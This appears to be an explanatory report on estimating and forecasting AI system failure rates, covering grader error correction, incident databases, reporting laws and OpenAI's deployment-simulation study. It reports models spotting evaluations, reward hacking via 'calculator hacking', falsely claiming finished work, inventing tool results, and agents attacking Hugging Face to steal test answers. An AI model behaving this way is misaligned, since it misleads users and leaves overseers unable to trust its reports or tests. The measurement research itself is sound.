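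Graders also miss failures that are in the log. *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 paper on production graders, examined agents that carry out transactions over several turns of conversation. A grader caught only about one in five of the kinds of defect present, and in one case it flagged nothing. If a grader like this flagged one output in ten, the true share of defective outputs could be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range only as a rough illustration, because a grader that catches a fifth of the kinds of defect may not catch a fifth of the defective outputs.

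False alarms cause a different problem when failures are rare. Suppose that a system fails on 10 outputs in every 100,000, and that its grader catches 95% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. This is what the grader would do with 100,000 outputs, on average:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Good outputs | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
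| Total | 109.5 | 99,890.5 | 100,000 |

Fewer than 9% of the flagged outputs are real failures. The grader is right about 99.9% of the outputs, but counting every flag as a failure would give a rate of about 109 per 100,000, almost 11 times the true rate.

### Recovering the true rate

The true rate can be recovered if the grader's error rates are known. Let r be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the grader catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. The flagged rate is

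**flagged rate = s × r + f × (1 − r)**

Solving for r gives

**r = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)**

In the example, this is (0.0010949 − 0.001) ÷ (0.95 − 0.001) = 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model graders. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the grader flags failures at a higher rate than good outputs.

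In practice, nobody knows s and f exactly. The next table shows what happens in the example if the assumed false alarm rate is slightly wrong.

| Assumed false alarm rate | Estimated failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05% | 63 |
| 0.09% | 21 |
| 0.10% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.11% | −0.5 |

An error of one-hundredth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate can double the estimate or make it negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem in medical screening, where the formula gives a negative share of sick people if the test flags fewer people than its assumed false alarm rate predicts. An error in s, the share of failures the grader catches, changes the estimate much less. If the operator assumed that the grader caught 80% of failures instead of 95%, the estimate would rise only from 10 to 12.

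*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when s − f is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. In the example, s − f is 0.949, close to its maximum of 1, but the estimate is still sensitive to small errors because almost all the flagged cases are false alarms, so the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers.

Grading more outputs reduces the error due to chance, but not the error due to a wrong value of f. Even if the operator knew s and f exactly, chance variation in the number of flags would move the estimate by about 22 per 100,000 in either direction over 100,000 outputs, and by about 2 per 100,000 over ten million.

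To measure f, people have to check a sample of outputs by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty from this sample, and a way to divide the checking between good and bad outputs that narrows the interval. For rare failures, the sample has to be huge. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 384,000 good outputs. People who read that many would also find about 38 failures, and counting those would give the failure rate to within about a third, which is more accurate than the corrected estimate.

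*Bias and Uncertainty* also describes an alternative called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in the hand-checked sample and adjusts it:

**estimate = rate in the checked sample + λ × (flagged rate in the full log − flagged rate in the checked sample)**

If the grader flags a larger share of the full log than of the sample, the sample probably has a lower failure rate than the log, so the estimate goes up. The number λ sets how much weight the grader gets, and is near zero for a useless grader. This method doesn't need a separate value for f, but it still needs enough failures in the checked sample. In the example, a checked sample of 10,000 outputs would contain one failure on average, and has about a 37% chance of containing none.

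A more practical approach is to have people review only what the grader flags. In the example, they would read about 109 outputs per 100,000 and confirm nine or ten failures. Dividing that count by s, which is 0.95 here, gives the true rate without using f. The estimate depends on s, so if the grader caught only 20% of failures, the same nine or ten would mean a true rate of about 48 per 100,000. Developers can test s by planting known failures in the log, but planted failures may be easier to catch than real ones.

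The grader's error rates may also change when the developer releases a new model. Reusing the old rates assumes that the grader is equally accurate on both models' outputs. If the new model's errors are more convincing, the grader will catch a smaller share of them, and the measured failure rate may fall even if the true rate has risen.

### Public collections of incidents

Outsiders can't read a company's logs, so they often turn to public lists of incidents. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors also search for cases. Most entries are based on news reports. By mid-November 2026 its numbering had reached 1,828.

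The database is growing faster than it used to. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covers 101 new entries from August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) counts 108 from November 2025 to January 2026. The database added 148 from May to July 2026 and roughly 210 more by mid-November. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, or 2.25-fold in total. The failure rate could still have fallen if use grew faster than incidents did.

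The counts also depend on how hard people look for incidents. Atherton writes in his roundup for May to July 2026 that stories about fake election videos led him to search for earlier cases in Kosovo. About 15 of the 148 new entries were from Kosovo, and he warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The batch also includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, so the date an entry was added is a poor guide to when the failure happened. The most recent years are the least complete because the database keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

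Each entry also counts as one incident, whatever its scale. One entry covers the messaging service Discord, whose automatic moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, while another covers a single delivery robot that crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago. Many other entries are about scams and faked images, where the AI did what its user wanted, so they aren't failures of the system in the usual sense.

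The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a much larger and more automated collection, described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI. One language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, where AI led to harm, or hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify each article in an event, and the event takes the most common label. Another model summarises the event and merges similar events.

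In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. About three weeks earlier it had listed about 18,935, so it was growing by nearly 30 a day.

Many of these entries don't describe a failure. Of the nine listed for 2 December 2026, six were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI might wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about deepfakes. Another entry was about a settlement Anthropic had reached the previous year with authors over pirated books. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become separate events, so a long-running story can produce several entries.

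The monitor has the same false alarm problem as any other grader. If its models wrongly accepted 1% of the roughly 970 irrelevant AI events each day, they would add almost ten false entries, about a third of the daily total.

The OECD divides its count of AI incidents and hazards by the total number of AI events in the news, and reports that this share has fallen. This corrects for the growing coverage of AI, but not for how much AI systems are used. More stories about AI companies' profits, for example, would lower the share without making any system more reliable. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly describes its results as patterns in media coverage.

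Both collections are still useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, and an engineer could use them to decide what a grader should look for.

### What developers have to report by law

Governments have begun to require incident reports from AI developers, as they already did for driverless cars and medical devices. The main rules for general AI developers are in California, New York and the European Union.

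| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
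| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | developers of the most capable general-purpose models | serious incidents | without undue delay |

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for critical safety incidents. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, either after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights or after the developer loses control of the model. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law reserves for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no injury, is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls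 or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

California's first AI safety law didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face, in which about 700 AI agents tried to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. A state official told a hearing in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill.

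Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, through a confidential portal linked from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Individual reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office must publish anonymised totals every year. The first are due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In November 2026, an expert-advised state report recommended expanding incident reporting, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), but the proposal is not yet law.

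The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a hiring model could therefore qualify even if no one is injured. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, was scheduled to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for such systems. It may therefore be some time before providers file many reports under Article 73.

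None of these rules requires a developer to report how much a system was used when reporting an incident. California's form has four fields: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York also requires a date, reasons and a description. The EU separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect data on how their systems perform in use, which could include usage figures, but Article 73 doesn't require those figures in an incident report.

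The reports would be much more informative if the form included the total number of conversations. If a developer had no critical incidents in a billion conversations, and would have detected any that occurred, the rate would be below about three per billion at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule.

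## Can failure rates be forecast before release?

Incident reports and field data arrive only after users have encountered failures. A company needs an estimate before it decides whether to release a model, and a customer needs one before deciding whether to buy it. Developers run many tests before release, but most of them can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

### Why ordinary tests give poor rates

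Zhao separates tests that look for faults from tests that estimate how often a system will fail. A tester who wants to find faults should pick hard cases, but the share of those cases that go wrong is a poor guide to how often the system will fail in everyday use. Estimating that rate is better done with fairly ordinary cases.

OpenAI's system cards report failure rates on prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and these rates are poor forecasts of failure in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of the prompts meant to test for it, and disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of the prompts for that. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports rates of only 0.014% for violent content and 0.11% for sexual content in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The test rate was about 1,200 times too high for violent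 content and 60 times too high for sexual content, so no single conversion factor would correct both. The tests also ranked the two problems in the wrong order, since sexual content was more common in use.

A set of hard prompts is also narrow, because it covers only the failures that somebody thought to collect. Four successive GPT-5 models produced no extremist content on OpenAI's prompts for that category, but in real use the rate of such content rose about 18-fold from one model to the next and later fell by more than half.

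The model may also recognise the test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 full records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. A model that can recognise tests doesn't necessarily do so while being tested, but sometimes it does. In tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned in 27% of cases that it was probably being evaluated. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Newer models also suspect more realistic material of being a test, including almost a tenth of the simulated coding tasks that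 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra.

### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method called deployment simulation, which avoids hand-picked prompts altogether. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any important ones to the list.
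4. Have a grader check each reply for everything on the list. The share of replies it flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare.

A random sample contains each kind of request about as often as users make it, so nobody has to work out the operational profile separately. The simulated conversations also look real to the model because only the last reply is simulated. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, almost the same share as for real conversations.

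Williams and colleagues tried the method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and the company's coding agent. For GPT-5.4 they tracked 20 categories, of which 11 were kinds of harmful content and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

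OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls its GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but the final ones were registered after the model's release. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. All the analysis of the three earlier models was retrospective.

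### How good were the forecasts?

The next table gives eight of the 20 categories, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact something its own reasoning treated as untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hadn't | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
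| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The 20 actual rates add up to about 1,440 per 100,000 replies. Some replies fall into more than one category, so the grader flagged at most 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies. The same grader produced the forecasts and the outcomes, so a close match between them doesn't show that either is the true rate.

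The forecast for tool results was only 4% too low, even though the rate had more than tripled since GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 per 100,000.

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a problem is getting worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the hard prompts on this question for the nine kinds of harmful content that both covered. In 13 cases over three releases, the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. The simulation had the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. (Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they never produced a failure and so gave no direction.)

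But a developer can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, as they did in those 13 cases. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 and the hard prompts in 16, a much smaller improvement than in the 13.

The hardest baseline to beat was a "no change" forecast, which assumes the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score measures how improbable the observed counts are under a forecast, so common failures dominate it. Large errors on false statements of fact and calculator hacking outweighed the simulation's success with tool results. The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer to the outcome than "no change" in eight of the 11 categories where the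 rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

An earlier version of the analysis looked more favourable because the researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate for false statements as 74 instead of 268, which made "no change" look like a very poor forecast for that category. They found the mistake after seeing the outcomes and published the corrected result.

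### Calculator hacking

The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser tool while behaving as though it were searching the web. This is a form of reward hacking, or scoring well in training without doing what the developer wanted. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If they had assumed that the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's, they would have forecast 11, which is too low by a factor of about three.

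To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. A perfect simulation would reproduce the real rates, so any gap must come from differences between the simulated setting and ChatGPT. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old and new conversations to measure how much changes in users' requests mattered. The simulated setting caused most of the largest errors. Without the errors from that source, the worst error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

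The researchers suspect that they generated replies through different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since corrected this. A behaviour involving the browser would plausibly be especially sensitive to such a difference. Until they test the corrected version on a new release, a developer can't be sure that a reassuring forecast isn't wrong by a factor of 21 again.

Better engineering wouldn't remove all of the forecast error, because the failure rate changes while a model is in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks that one model was in use than it did from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's instructions. The researchers think sampling only the most recent conversations would help.

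### New kinds of failure, and rare ones

Only the third step of the method, searching for misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, can reveal an unforeseen failure. The one test case is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulated release of that model and found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single success, achieved after the real release, with a behaviour that was fairly common.

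For GPT-5.4, the search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, so the researchers conclude that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A behaviour that frequent should appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assume that the search always finds a behaviour that appears at least ten times. Their evidence for this assumption is again calculator hacking.

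For known kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI estimates that the lowest failure rate it can forecast is about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that rare has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial testing for rare and severe harms.

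Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, working from about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. They gave that model each task's original record, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

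A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to identify the real record in each pair. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them (50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart). When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones. This is good evidence that the simulator is realistic, though a better judge might still spot differences.

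### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers don't have ChatGPT's logs, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three newer models regenerate the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

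Public conversations two or three years old predicted failures better than one might expect. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked at five models and found that the public data even reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a similar rate to real use. But individual forecasts could be far off, and the range containing 95% of them extended to errors of about 11-fold.

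The errors were worst for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as inventing tool results. Raw errors in the six categories of this type were about 37 times as large as in the rest. A few extreme misses probably explain most of that difference, because the average error across all eight misalignment categories was only 3.6-fold. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the sample includes little that resembles an agent's work.

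Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, although forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies on WildChat prompts, but they lacked the private data from the other companies needed to check that ranking against real use.

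### Weighting tests by expected use

A company launching a new kind of product has no old conversations to replay, but it can still forecast the failure rate from an operational profile. It divides the inputs into groups and weights each group's failure rate by its expected use, as in the example of the online shop and the telephone company.

Images are harder to divide up, and two that look identical to a person can get different labels from a classifier. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore test many small variations of the known examples. They first demonstrate the method on a toy problem in which a neural network classifies points in a square.

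The researchers divided the input space, a square with sides of length 1, into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. The closest two points with different correct labels were 0.004013 apart, so each cell should have only one correct label. They estimated how often inputs would land in each cell by smoothing the data they had, assuming it was a fair sample of future use. They then tested random points in each cell to estimate its failure rate, multiplied that rate by the cell's estimated share of use, and added up the results.

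This gave a failure rate of 0.49%. A plain average over the cells gave 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs fell.

The same network got 1.8% of an ordinary test set wrong. If the data are a fair sample of future use, that error rate is a direct estimate of the failure rate, so the two figures should roughly agree. One possible reason for the gap is that the method counts the network's own most common answer as correct in cells with no data, so a network that is wrong throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score for it. Zhao and colleagues admit that this is a strong assumption.

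Their margin of error also looks too small. They report a 97.5% upper bound of 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound matches adding 1.96 times the variance. If the variance in their table is right, the bound should be about 0.9%.

For real images, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so there are too many to test. The researchers compressed each image into 8 or 16 numbers, divided that smaller space into regions, and tested only those with the most expected use. For handwritten digits, they tested 170,000 regions in about 20 hours of computing. The estimated failure rate was 3.7%, compared with 2.4% on the ordinary test set. For small colour photographs it was 23%, compared with 8.5%. These classifiers were much worse on slight variations of an image than on the original. This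 matters in use only to the extent that real cameras produce such variations, but the method assumes that all variations within a small region are equally likely. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, a later version of this work, tests a random selection of regions instead of the most used ones.

### Language models and teams of agents

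Language models need a different way of dividing inputs, because nobody can put every possible request on a grid. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues' method, HIP-LLM, sorts tasks by subject. In their experiments, coding and reasoning are separate domains, and coding is split into basic Python and data science. Results in one part of a domain affect the estimates for the other parts, so failures at basic Python worsen the forecast for data science, even if few data science tests exist. Coding failures don't affect the forecast for reasoning.

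The method also lets an assessor start with a range of beliefs instead of a single one. For example, an assessor might expect a model to succeed on 80% to 90% of tasks, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 past results would justify. HIP-LLM repeats the calculation across this range and reports the lowest and highest estimates. In a simplified version with one kind of task, if the model then succeeded on 40 of 50 tests, its estimated success rate would be between 80% and 87%, depending on the starting belief. After 800 successes in 1,000 tests, it would be between 80% and 81%. If the range is wide, the assessor needs more data before relying on the forecast.

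HIP-LLM requires someone to supply the mix of tasks, and in the main experiments the researchers based it on the sizes of the test sets. The method also treats tasks as independent, so it can't handle agents that remember earlier work.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, November 2026) extended the method to teams of agents. In its example, three models read the same official web page about a chemical and list its hazard codes, and the team reports every code that at least two of them list. The researchers estimated each model's failure rate separately and then calculated how often the team would fail, assuming that 80% of the chemicals in use would have more than one code.

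| | Failures in testing | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 90 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 87 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 90 | 34% to 38% |
| Team, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Team, from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

Voting protected well against the weakest model but did not clearly beat the best one, because two weaker models can outvote it. On chemicals with several codes, Gemini failed on 10% of runs and Qwen on 43%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 4% of runs. At that rate, the test should have had about three double failures, but it had none, so the calculated rate was somewhat too high.

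The team's only failure happened when a call to Gemini didn't go through. The two remaining models then had to agree, but one left out a code. The calculation didn't account for lost calls, though it did include the chance that the voting software itself fails. If that chance were 5%, the team would be little better than Gemini alone.

The test covered only nine chemicals, with ten runs each, and ten runs on one chemical provide much less evidence than one run on each of ten chemicals. When the researchers counted failures by chemical instead of by run, the ranges for the team and GPT-5-mini overlapped too much to tell which was more reliable. Tunctürk and colleagues present the study as a demonstration of the method, which seems right.

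### Estimating failures too rare to sample

All of these methods require some observed failures. If n trials produce none, testers can only put an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For very rare failures, they can use importance sampling, which means testing more often where failures are most likely and then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 100,000. Every dangerous answer is about the dose of a medicine. Such questions make up 0.1% of conversations, and the chatbot gets 1% of them dangerously wrong. A random sample of 20,000 conversations would have an 82% chance of containing no failure. A tester could instead make half of the sample questions about doses, which should produce about 100 failures. The estimate is then

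**failure rate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ (frequency in use ÷ frequency in the test), summed over the failures**

Suppose there were 100 failures, all on questions about doses, in the n = 20,000 conversations tested. These questions make up 0.1% of use but 50% of the test, so each failure on them is weighted by 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002. The estimated failure rate in use is 100 × 0.002 ÷ 20,000, or one in 100,000, with a margin of error of about 20%.

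The method assumes that the test includes every kind of input that can fail, in known proportions. In the example, the tester also checked 10,000 conversations on other subjects and found no failures. That rules out a failure rate above about 3 in 10,000 on those subjects, which is still 30 times the estimate for the whole chatbot. A single failure among them would count as almost 2 instead of 0.002, making the estimate 11 times as high. The tester therefore needs a good reason to believe that the other subjects are safe. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future simulations, but warn that it won't reveal failures caused by a new ability that old conversations don't use.

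Zhao and colleagues use a related technique for images. It generates random variations of an image, keeps those that come closest to being misclassified, and varies them again. If each round keeps the closest tenth and it takes six rounds to reach a wrong answer, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating this takes only a few thousand variations instead of millions.

Extrapolation is useful when no failure has appeared. A language model's replies vary randomly, so even a prompt that usually gets a safe answer has some small chance of getting a harmful one. A tester can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer from the probabilities the model gives to each word, without waiting for the answer to appear. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues measured this chance for many prompts and looked at how the highest value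 grew as they added more prompts.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the harmful answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-ten-million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will produce the harmful answer one time in ten, although the tester has never seen it happen. The researchers fit their line on a scale that keeps the forecast probability below 1. They found that such forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested, on behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemistry.

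The forecast assumes that the worst prompts in the sample and the far worse ones outside it follow the same curve. Butler and Finelli's objection to reliability growth models applies here too, although extrapolating by a factor of 1,000 is a much smaller step than the 11 orders of magnitude they considered. The sample must also have the same mix of prompts as real use. If users find a new way around the model's safeguards after release, the sample won't contain anything like it, and the forecast will be too low.

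## Do failure rates from conventional software apply to neural systems?

Engineers have studied failures in conventional software for half a century, and some of that work can help in judging a new neural network with little operating history. The statistical methods for drawing conclusions from failure counts carry over well. The numbers, such as Adams's figures for IBM's products or the failure rates that IEC 61508 lists for each safety level, carry over less well because most of them depend on how people write, check and repair conventional code.

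### The methods carry over

The formula for the probability of failure on demand and the 3/n rule for a run without failures don't depend on how the software was made, so they apply to both a neural network with frozen weights and a hand-written program. Zhao argues the same for language models, because they are still software and reliability means the same thing for them, though it is much harder to model how people use them and how they fail.

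In one of Zhao's invented examples, a company will accept a billing chatbot only if tests show, at 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. The tests put the rate at 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%. Twelve failures in 667 conversations would give roughly these figures. The company should not accept the chatbot yet, although it may well be good enough. If the rate stayed at 1.8%, testing about 1,400 conversations in total would bring the upper bound below 2.5%. An engineer could do the same calculation for conventional software, such as a payroll program.

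Tests of language models often violate the assumption that trials are independent. Replies in the same conversation share a history, and many conversations can rely on the same out-of-date document. Suppose a test has 2,000 replies, 20 from each of 100 conversations, and failures within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2. By a standard formula from survey statistics, those replies contain only as much information as about 417 independent replies (2,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2)). If none of them failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7% instead of 0.15%.

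The statistics also don't cover attackers, who choose inputs to make a system fail. Zhao says security needs its own argument, which is true of conventional software too.

### Which numbers could anyone borrow?

Failure rates vary widely across conventional software. An IBM product with 100 of Adams's typical faults would fail about once in 10,000 hours of continuous operation, while the A330's sudden pitch-down happened once in 28 million flight hours. Applying either figure to a neural network requires a reason to think the network resembles that product.

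*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) suggests that neural networks are much less reliable than the best conventional software. It compares a 5% error rate on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that critical subsystems can have, and calls the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone".

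The 5% is the share of photographs a network labels wrongly, while the 10⁻⁹ in IEC 61508 is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. If a car's vision system processed ten images a second and misread 5% of them, it would make 1,800 errors an hour. Cars with learned vision crash far less often than that, because the next image or another sensor corrects many errors, and many others do no harm. The 5% is also out of date, since the National Academies themselves show the ImageNet error rate falling below 3%.

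They are probably still right that training alone won't produce a system that anyone could show to be this reliable, because Butler and Finelli's calculations about testing time also apply to networks. But we can't tell from the comparison how large the gap is.

### No specification to check against

Airliner software has a good record partly because reviewers check the code against written requirements. For a learned component, the National Academies write, the specification is a set of training examples, which will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of camera image and lidar reading. Developers have to assume that the network will respond sensibly to inputs between the examples, and that assumption can fail without anyone noticing. One network that learned to tell bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, an error that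 labelling every photograph correctly would not have prevented.

Mathematical proof is even harder to apply. Bishop explains that proving critical code free of faults would support any target, even 10⁻⁹, although the requirements or the proof tools could still contain errors. Such a proof starts from a formal statement of what the software must do, which nobody yet knows how to write for a task like recognising cars in images. Existing proofs for networks cover narrow properties, such as whether small pixel changes can alter the label, and the methods don't scale to large networks.

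Following a strict process doesn't guarantee a low failure rate for conventional software either. Bishop finds "very little empirical evidence" that software built to the strictest level of IEC 61508 achieves 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, which is a good reason not to infer failure rates from a standard for any software. But this doesn't strengthen the case for neural networks, because the best evidence for airliner software is its decades of service, and the programs with that record went through checks that can't be applied to a network.

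### Many weak spots instead of a few faults

Suppose two systems each fail on 1% of demands. A single fault causes all of the first system's failures, while the second's come from 10,000 unrelated weak spots, each of which turns up once in a million demands. The two would do equally well in a test, but repairing one defect would reduce the first system's failure rate to zero and the second's only to 0.9999%.

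Adams's products were more like the system with one fault, because 1.4% of their faults caused over half of their failures. Some evidence suggests that networks are more like the system with 10,000 weak spots. When researchers added an invisibly faint pattern to a photograph of a school bus, an early image classifier called AlexNet labelled the photograph an ostrich. Such patterns exist for many images. RobustBench measures accuracy under attacks of this kind, and the National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not got much above 70% on it.

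Scattered weak spots also make each test less informative. A calculator that ignores spaces will give the same answer to "17+25" and "17 + 25", so one test covers both. A language model may answer one wording of a question correctly and another wrongly. Suppose a chatbot always answers the usual wording of a refund question correctly, but always fails on a wording that 5% of customers use. A test with only the usual wording would show no failures. Zhao therefore wants assessors to estimate how often people ask each question and how often they use each wording.

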